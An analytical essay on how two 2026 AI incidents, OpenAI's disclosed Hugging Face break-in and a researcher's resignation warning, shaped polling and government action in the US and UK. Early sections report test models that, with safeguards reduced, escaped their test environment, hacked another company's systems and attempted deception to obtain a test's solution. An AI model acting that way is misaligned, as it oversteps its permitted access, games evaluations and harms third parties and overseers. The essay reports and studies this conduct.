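On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the models were trying to get the solution to a test, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for that test.

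The companies drew different lessons from the incident. OpenAI called it unprecedented and its own findings preliminary, and argued that models with such abilities could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved his company's long-held belief that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. The two companies were competing to shape how people understood the event, as officials and their critics do after other disasters, and neither mentioned human extinction.

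In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* on 9–11 May, 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In another on 25–27 July, a few days after the disclosure, the figures were 63%, 24% and 2% respectively (YouGov, *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*, 2026). The drop in the share who thought AI was developing too fast may not mean that Americans became calmer.

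The May answers add up to 100% and the July answers to only 89%, so the July poll probably let people say they were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion in July, the shares were:

too fast: 63 ÷ 89 = 71%

about right: 24 ÷ 89 = 27%

too slow: 2 ÷ 89 = 2%

These are exactly the May figures. As far as this question can show, the disclosure changed nothing in the first week.

The break-in may still have persuaded the people who heard about it. If 30% of Americans had heard of it by the July poll and it changed the minds of one in ten of them, the national figure would move by 3 percentage points, which is within that poll's margin of error. To see the effect of an event that few people notice, researchers have to tell people about it and see how they react.

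### Telling people about the incident

Engagious, a company that tests political messages, ran two rounds of dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes what happened when the company changed its script between the rounds.

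In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. More details had emerged by then, and the story covered the model's escape from its test environment, its hacking and its attempts at deception.

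Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified by it. They had dismissed talk of future catastrophe as scaremongering in July, but found it plausible in August. The company had expected to win people's trust by opening with familiar complaints about jobs, children and privacy, and had not foreseen that it would also need an example of real harm.

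Gwern Branwen predicted that people would laugh off early incidents as minor bugs. These participants did not, at least when they heard about one from a script designed to persuade them. The result also suggests why the industry's warnings have limited reach. People who distrust Altman learn little from his opinion but may still learn something from what his company's models did. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

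The evidence is weak, however, for several reasons:

- **Small groups.** Focus groups are small and not representative, and Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their scores.
- **No control group.** Nobody heard the old script in August, when people may have been more worried anyway.
- **Two changes in one.** Engagious removed the industry leaders and added the incident at the same time. Conservatives may have warmed to the script partly because it no longer mentioned Musk, Altman and Amodei.
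- **Other new material.** The August script replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which did much better. It also openly admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction.

The science fiction may have mattered a great deal. After hearing the August script, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which machines turn on people. Films supply vivid examples that come to mind easily, but these examples are not evidence. The break-in shows that models can attack another company's systems, but it doesn't make the plot of *The Terminator* more realistic.

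Engagious' outline of the story also doesn't mention that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. Listeners need to know this to judge how much the incident reveals about AI in ordinary use.

Engagious could have tested what worked by randomly assigning people to scripts that included the industry leaders, the incident, both or neither. It could also have asked people how likely they thought a catastrophe was. "Plausible" can mean a 2% chance to one person and a 60% chance to another, so we can't tell from the groups whether the story led people to a reasonable estimate or an exaggerated one.

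### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly backed him, estimating a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years and saying the company had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

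Coxon's post drew about a hundred times as many views as Mrinank Sharma's had in February, according to Lichtenberg's counts, which cover roughly the first two days of each post. It drew about sixteen times the 6.1 million views of Jan Leike's 2024 post, but Leike's count may include later views, in which case the gap over the first two days was larger. A view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, and one person can account for several.

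One possible explanation for the gap, which Lichtenberg emphasises, is hostility to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Opposition to them was only just becoming a majority view when Sharma's post appeared, and it then kept growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys in which the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July.

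People's opinion of AI itself did not get worse in those months. In the same two surveys, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was also about the same in September as in March. Sharma and Coxon were therefore speaking to publics that disliked AI about equally, so general hostility to AI can't explain why one reached a hundred times as many people as the other. Hostility to data centres might explain it, but only if anger about electricity bills makes people more interested in warnings of extinction.

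An availability cascade could also give similar posts very different results. A few popular accounts might have shared Coxon's post early and Sharma's late or not at all. This explanation is hard to reject because it would fit almost any pattern of success and failure. A researcher could test it by checking who shared each post in its first hours.

The most specific explanation is that Hubinger corroborated the warning. Axios judged that it became "vastly more explosive" once he backed it. He still worked at Anthropic, which was weeks from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, so he had apparent reasons to keep quiet. People usually find testimony more credible when it harms the witness. But some commentators thought frightening claims about its product would help Anthropic, and anyone who believed that had little reason to give his support extra weight.

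In a Politico poll on 13–15 September, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll can't show whether Hubinger's reply persuaded anyone, because it includes no responses from before he spoke.

The July break-in may also have prepared the audience. Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Sharma had no such incident or letter to point to. But most people in the August focus groups had not heard of the break-in, so it probably influenced journalists and politicians more than the general public.

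### A probability heard as an alarm

Hubinger's reply is a rare case of a numerical claim reaching a mass audience during a shock. Hinton had already given a similar number, and Axios recalls that Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". According to Axios, people outside the laboratories increasingly heard such estimates "as a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment".

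Those people were not misreading the number. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10% and the danger is the same every year, the yearly chance is:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1%

That is several times a 40-year-old American's chance of dying in a given year. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should be alarmed. Researchers who use "10%" to mean "we have very little idea" are the ones using the number unusually.

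The Politico poll, which Public First conducted a week after the post, comes closest to measuring whether people mistook "above 10%" for "it will happen". Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of these, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Even during the panic, more than twice as many people chose "significant" or "moderate" as chose "almost certain".

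Still, 17% of Americans chose "almost certain", which is far stronger than anything Hubinger had claimed. American intelligence analysts use the phrase for odds of at least 95%. Some respondents may have been expressing how strongly they felt, like the quarter of Americans who once told YouGov that aliens were likely to wipe out humanity. The question also asked about AI destroying humanity eventually, which is likelier than AI doing so within ten years. Without an earlier poll with the same wording, nobody can tell whether that share had grown since August.

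Both of the claims that spread most widely in September left the outcome uncertain, since Coxon wrote "could" and Hubinger gave odds. This is weak evidence against the view that shocks favour whoever sounds surest. However, Hubinger also wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, so his readers saw both odds and a statement of conviction.

### The polls in order

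The table lists American polls from 2026 by the dates people answered them. It marks polls for which only a publication date is known.

| People answered | Reported by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February – 20 March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% expect AI to be bad for the country, 49% oppose local data centres |
| 19–23 March | Bloomberg | 55% expect more harm than good in daily life |
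| 31 March – 2 April | YouGov | 45% are concerned that AI will end the human race |
| 4–11 May | Gallup | 39% think AI does more harm than good |
| 29 May – 3 June | The Argument | 27% think extinction likely, 6% name AI as a top-two issue |
| 16 June – 19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 39% expect AI to be bad for the country, 61% oppose local data centres |
| **21 July** | | **OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in** |
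| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% think AI is advancing too quickly |
| **8 September** | | **Coxon resigns** |
| 13–15 September | The Express Tribune | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 53% expect more harm than good in daily life |
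| Published 8 October | Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* | 64% think AI is developing too fast |
| 9–13 October | Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* | 17% call AI extremely bad for society, 2% extremely good |

The polls differ in quality. Roser's comparison covers five surveys that recruited people at random, including Quinnipiac's telephone polls and the Annenberg panel. It leaves out polls that use online panels anyone can join, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Anyone can join YouGov's panel too, so small groups giving extreme answers in its polls deserve some suspicion, as do the 17% in another online poll who called AI's destruction of humanity almost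 certain.

#### Changes that predate the shocks

OpenAI's disclosure did not cause the growth in opposition to data centres, because Annenberg had finished its second survey two days earlier. Hugging Face reported the break-in during the last week of the survey, without knowing whose model was responsible, but that was too late to affect most respondents. The rise is unusually well established because Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people both times, and opposition among them grew by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

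The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their own lives also rose before the shocks. Quinnipiac's figure went up 11 points in the year to March 2026, then stood at 55% before the two shocks and 53% after them. This is the best comparison in the table, since the same pollster asked the same question before and after both events, and it shows no rise in expected harm after the shocks.

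#### Changes that might be due to a shock

In April, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Much of the 28-point gap comes from the wording, because the Quinnipiac statement is much easier to agree with. In addition, 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, compared with about 2% of Quinnipiac's, and excluding them shrinks the gap to about 20 points. Some of the remainder may be a real effect of the shocks, but the two polls can't show how much.

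The 27% of voters who thought extinction likely in June and the 37% of adults who called the risk "significant" or "almost certain" in September are also not directly comparable, because a risk can be significant without being likely. A person who agreed with Hubinger that the odds were above 10% could have said "not likely" in June and "significant" in September without changing their mind.

YouGov's headlines suggest an effect on public opinion. In mid-September, after what it called a series of warnings that week, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. It reported a US poll from 18–21 September under the title *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Given the timing, the warnings probably contributed to Britons' worry, but people can become more worried without coming to believe a particular claim about AI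 risk.

The insiders Coxon and Hubinger warned mainly about AI escaping human control, but even in September this was not most people's main fear. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Many people fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon's post, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but still wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

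In October, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, almost the same share as in July. Different companies ran the polls and the questions may differ, so the similarity is only weak evidence that September's events did not change opinion.

None of these autumn polls repeated The Argument's question about voters' most important issues. That is unfortunate, because shocks most reliably change an issue's salience. A third Annenberg survey of the same panel would help settle what effect the shocks had. Its organisers could repeat the earlier questions, ask whether respondents had heard of the break-in or of Coxon, and compare how answers changed among those who had and those who had not.

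### The party split

National averages obscure a large rise in concern among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The shocks can't have caused this gap between the parties. In March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the danger that any technology would end the human race. Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned, according to the Pew analysis reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). A year later, the figures were 56% and 49%, according to Roser,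 in a survey that ended more than three weeks before the July disclosure.

The change of president is a more likely cause. Since returning to office in 2025, Donald Trump has promoted AI and dismissed warnings that it could destroy humanity. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Democrats who trusted AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in the summer of 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The national figure barely changed, at 46%. Many people seem to have adjusted their opinion of AI to match their opinion of the government promoting it. This fits Albertson and Gadarian's argument that once the parties fight over an issue, anxious people turn to their own party.

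The September shock may have widened the partisan gap, although no pair of polls proves it. After Coxon's post, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap was much larger for strong worry, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious in YouGov's poll of 18–21 September. These polls asked different questions from the earlier ones, so the larger gap could reflect the wording as well as the shock.

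The partisan split over extinction does not extend to every question about AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats, to 69%, and by 15 points among Republicans, to 54%. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. In Engagious' July groups, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation". So a politician who wants such rules may not need to persuade Republican voters that AI could kill everyone.

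## How AI shocks changed what governments did

Majorities in both American parties want strict rules for AI, but a law can take years to pass even with majority support. Past disasters give a rough idea of when governments act after a shock and which warnings they act on.

### What followed earlier disasters

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, studied the responses to three crises. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, asked when alarming events lead to international agreements. Between them they cover these cases:

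| Event | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty | The harm stayed inside the United States |
| Ozone hole, discovered 1985 | Binding Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The chemical company DuPont already had profitable substitutes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | A trusted nuclear agency already existed |
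| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | New capital rules for banks and a board to monitor them | Every major economy suffered at once |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | The same agency existed |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Clearer norms, no new rules | No institution had authority over such attacks |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States | Governments disputed where the virus came from |

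Chernobyl led to treaties fastest. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout, and did not give a full account until late August. By the end of September, governments had agreed on one convention for notifying other countries of an accident and another for helping countries respond to one.

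The Option Space gives much of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union already belonged to it, experts on both sides of the Cold War trusted it, and its staff knew how to draft treaties. By comparison, the Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months, even with a fast-track procedure.

The conventions filled a gap that Chernobyl had exposed, since no international rule had obliged a country to warn its neighbours about a radioactive leak. They didn't settle the public's much larger worry about whether nuclear power was safe. After Fukushima, governments agreed nothing binding, although the accident got the same maximum severity rating and the same agency dealt with it. One possible reason is that Fukushima exposed no gap that was as easy to fill.

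WannaCry is the closest precedent for the Hugging Face break-in, and it mostly failed to change what governments did internationally. In May 2017 the malicious software locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. It disrupted more than a third of England's hospital trusts and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. By the evening of the first day, a researcher had stopped the attack by buying a web address that the software checked.

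Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. Other governments condemned attacks on hospitals, but Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that little international regulation followed because nobody had prepared a way to negotiate it. They also think governments can coordinate more easily on narrow technical crises than on broad ones, because politicians can leave the narrow ones to experts. An AI break-in that ends within days is therefore more likely to lead to national reforms than to a treaty.

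The newsletter The Option Space lists five conditions for an agreement: an established institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, aligned political incentives, and a ready solution. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so a handful of cases can't show which conditions matter. The newsletter calls its list a rough map.

The July break-in met perhaps two of the five conditions. Its cause was clear, because OpenAI identified its own models as the source, and companies had already published proposals for testing. But one company suffered most of the harm, the United States and China are rivals in AI, and no international body has both the technical expertise and the standing to bring the two countries together.

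### Officials before and after ChatGPT

Few researchers have asked officials the same questions before and after an AI shock. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023 (*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
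| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| AI's effects up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's effects up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is about three times the margin of error for such a comparison. The gap between the parties also halved, from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT had harmed almost nobody by then, so a demonstration of what AI could do seems to have been enough to shift opinion. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences that year.

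Officials had become more certain that AI should be regulated, but many still did not feel able to regulate it themselves. Across the two surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt well enough informed. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of war between great powers. The harms most of them expected were familiar ones, such as more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%).

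Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, 440% more than the year before, and enacted 14 of them. The new laws covered topics such as police use of AI, automated profiling and faked political advertisements. In Congress, the number of AI bills doubled to 181, but no comprehensive law passed.

An international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced a non-binding declaration. Britain also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and about ten other countries created similar bodies. Three years later, the British institute's advice had a more visible effect on a prime minister than either of the 2026 shocks did.

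### Washington in June 2026

The American government's most forceful action on AI came before the July disclosure. Early in June, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

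Lawfare reported these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) and pointed out that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The legal basis for the withdrawal was the security risk of foreign access, which did not require the government to take a view on human extinction. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, the journalist Manthorpe describes "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States when Washington cut off access to one of the models, Anthropic's Fable.

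It is hard to say which estimates of risk the administration relied on, and nobody outside it can tell whether officials saw the odds of various harms and weighed them carefully. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

Companies had also published proposals by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to go further than the order and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. OpenAI had published its plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release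 of a model that failed, while OpenAI's plan would not give its evaluator that power. Neither plan was ready to enact, because someone still had to define the thresholds and set up the testing bodies.

Some states had already passed AI laws. Amodei lists laws from California and New York in 2025 and Illinois in early 2026, all of which require companies to be more open about risks. California's law, SB 53, explicitly covers loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's legislators therefore passed a law on one of the dangers that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger warned about a year later, but they set a threshold far short of extinction.

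### From the break-in to a bill

Some British decisions came too early to be responses to the shocks, though they look like them. University of Salford's *Andy Burnham appoints UK's first dedicated AI Minister* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, so the appointment of Kanishka Narayan can't have been a reaction to it. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a report on the September warnings, mentions that Burnham had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. But a letter from Parliament dated 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned, had already congratulated him on attending Cabinet.

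That letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is the clearest official response to the break-in. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, described the incident and asked Narayan what it meant for Britain's approach to AI safety. She also asked what companies had to report about such incidents, and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new legal duties. She didn't mention extinction, and the rest of the letter was about a conflict of interest at a public body that funds research.

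In the United States, the first big initiative after the disclosure came from the AI industry's own staff. More than 1,100 of them signed a letter asking the government for tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, because no government at the time had the means to slow it down. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

Coxon's post drew a much faster political response. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

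Burnham was calmer when he faced questions in the Commons after Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%. AJ Bell reports that he agreed AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help to keep people safe. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Burnham could have acted on access to models, but he had no way to change the chance of extinction.

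Some initiatives brought the two shocks together. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for senators of both parties to hear from Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra on 16 September. Hinton and Tegmark had been giving warnings for years, and Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, so senators could hear both a general warning and an account of a particular incident. Companies were also moving to slow AI. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the leading laboratories, though other forces were still pushing for speed.

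On 23 September, Sanders unveiled the strongest proposal so far, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill acts on the most extreme warning, but it is unlikely to pass because it would need Republican votes and the signature of a president who has dismissed such warnings. Even in the busy year after ChatGPT's release, state legislators enacted only about 7% of the AI bills they introduced.

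The idea also predates September. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued to members of Britain's governing party that superintelligence should be regulated because AI developers do not know how to control systems smarter than they are. The shocks gave that argument a larger audience.

### Britain in November

Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe wrote that AI was "not a priority" for him. By 22 September Burnham had said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

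*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the measures Burnham announced. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and, at the G20, seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good. The government also cited £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

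Burnham's reasons came mostly from the AI Security Institute. In a letter to him that the government published the same day, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that developers have no known way to make sure a model consistently does what they intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes the institute's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. As a sign of how much AI research AI already does, the institute cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares.

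These are confident statements about what nobody knows how to do, not predictions that AI will escape control. The warnings Burnham repeated included no probability. Officials could act on them without one because, if nobody can show that a safety method works, it makes sense to have it checked independently whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 30%.

In his office's summary, Burnham said that it "looks like we could be approaching" a point at which AI develops with little or no human involvement, but his quoted statement dropped the caveat and said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a more measured claim, that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". Unlike the British government before the Iraq war, Burnham had the underlying advice published the same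 afternoon, so anyone could compare it with what he said.

A real attack also influenced the announcement. Hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham believed there was evidence AI had helped them. His office listed an investigation, an expert review, and a check of every department's cyber defences as immediate steps. It also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The previous government had announced the bill in 2024, and the new part was an amendment that commits ministers to review whether the rules should also cover government services.

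Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but he did not announce a power to demand access to models. Two weeks earlier, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) had pointed out that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill because it can't compel them to share anything. Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended in March that governments give such institutes formal powers before a crisis, but Britain still hadn't done so after two shocks and a withheld model.

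### Limits based on ability

Some of the companies' proposals avoid the argument over how likely an AI catastrophe is. On 23 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before each further step. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

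Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 64^(1/3) = 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models score lower. A limit on perplexity would presumably set a score that no laboratory may go below until it has shown that its safeguards work.

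Bank regulators adopted a similar design after 2008. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a scoring system for the largest banks, under which a bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Regulators don't have to agree on the chance of another crash before they act. Similarly, someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% could agree on a limit with someone who puts it at 60%.

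Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A concrete measure can therefore help people agree on a rule while missing the danger they are worried about. OpenAI's plan also has no regulator to enforce it, unlike the banks' thresholds.

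### Rules made on other grounds

The European Union relaxed some of its AI rules just after the July disclosure. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The timing is a coincidence, because the European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments have to approve such a law before it can take effect. The delay also has little to do with loss of control, since the high-risk category mainly concerns uses such as hiring and credit scoring. From 2 December, the same amendment bans apps that make fake nude images of people.

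In the United States, voters imposed restrictions of their own. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The news outlet Capital B reported that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had already moved to pause or restrict data centres they had once welcomed, Lichtenberg recounts. Voters who fear human extinction from AI could also support such measures, but the campaigns didn't need to make that argument.

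### Which claims officials acted on

The main actions compare as follows:

| Action | Harm it addresses | What existed beforehand | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to withdraw models | Foreign access to powerful AI | Export-control powers | In force for 19 days |
| State transparency laws | Catastrophic incidents | Drafts that Anthropic supported | Law |
| EU ban on nude-image apps | Sexual abuse | An amendment already under negotiation | Law |
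| Ballot measures | Bills, water, pollution | Local campaigns | Mostly passed |
| UK cyber bill | Attacks on essential services | A bill announced in 2024 | Not yet passed |
| Sanders's bill | Superintelligence | Work on a bill to pause AI | Not passed |
| Manchester Compact | Loss of human control | Government testing institute | Aim for 2027 |
| OpenAI's limits | Loss of human control | Published test scores | Voluntary proposal |

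Extinction warnings have so far produced statements, briefings, diplomacy and a bill, while the binding measures have been based on narrower harms. This fits the events view, under which officials act when a proposal is ready, and not the idea that the most confident warning has the most influence. Sanders's proposed ban, which comes closest to matching a confident claim of catastrophe, is among the measures least likely to pass.

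The table can't show whether concreteness or readiness mattered more, because the two occur together. Someone drafting a law has to say what it forbids, which is easier for fake nude images or late reporting of a cyberattack than for human extinction. To separate their effects, researchers would need cases in which officials had a finished proposal about an abstract danger, or a concrete harm and no proposal. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions is close to the second kind, and it led mostly to reviews.

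It is also too soon to conclude that the extinction warnings failed. The fastest agreements in the comparison, the conventions that followed Chernobyl, took five months. By 5 December, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure and three since Coxon resigned. The Montreal Protocol came two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole, and the pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate. A Manchester Compact in 2027 would be quick by those standards, if governments agree on anything binding.

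### Showing that a shock was the cause

Dates can show that a shock didn't cause a policy, as they do for the June withdrawal and the European delay, but they can't show that it did. There was much other AI news in the autumn of 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention AI agents that hacked governments and terrorists who tried to turn language models into weapons. Any of this news could have influenced Burnham, and his office's November announcement mentioned neither the Hugging Face break-in nor Coxon.

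Better evidence would come from documents written at the time. If the July break-in changed British policy, drafts and minutes from August should mention it, and the resulting measures should address what it exposed, such as the lack of a duty to report incidents. Onwurah's letter meets both tests, although she only asks questions in it. For Coxon's warning, researchers could look for proposals that officials had shelved before 8 September and revived afterwards. They could start with Burnham's G20 plan, which he made public two weeks after Coxon's post.

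If the September briefing influenced senators, those who attended should have become more likely than similar colleagues to sponsor bills on AI. Because senators chose whether to attend, a researcher would have to compare attendees with non-attendees who had the same earlier record on AI.

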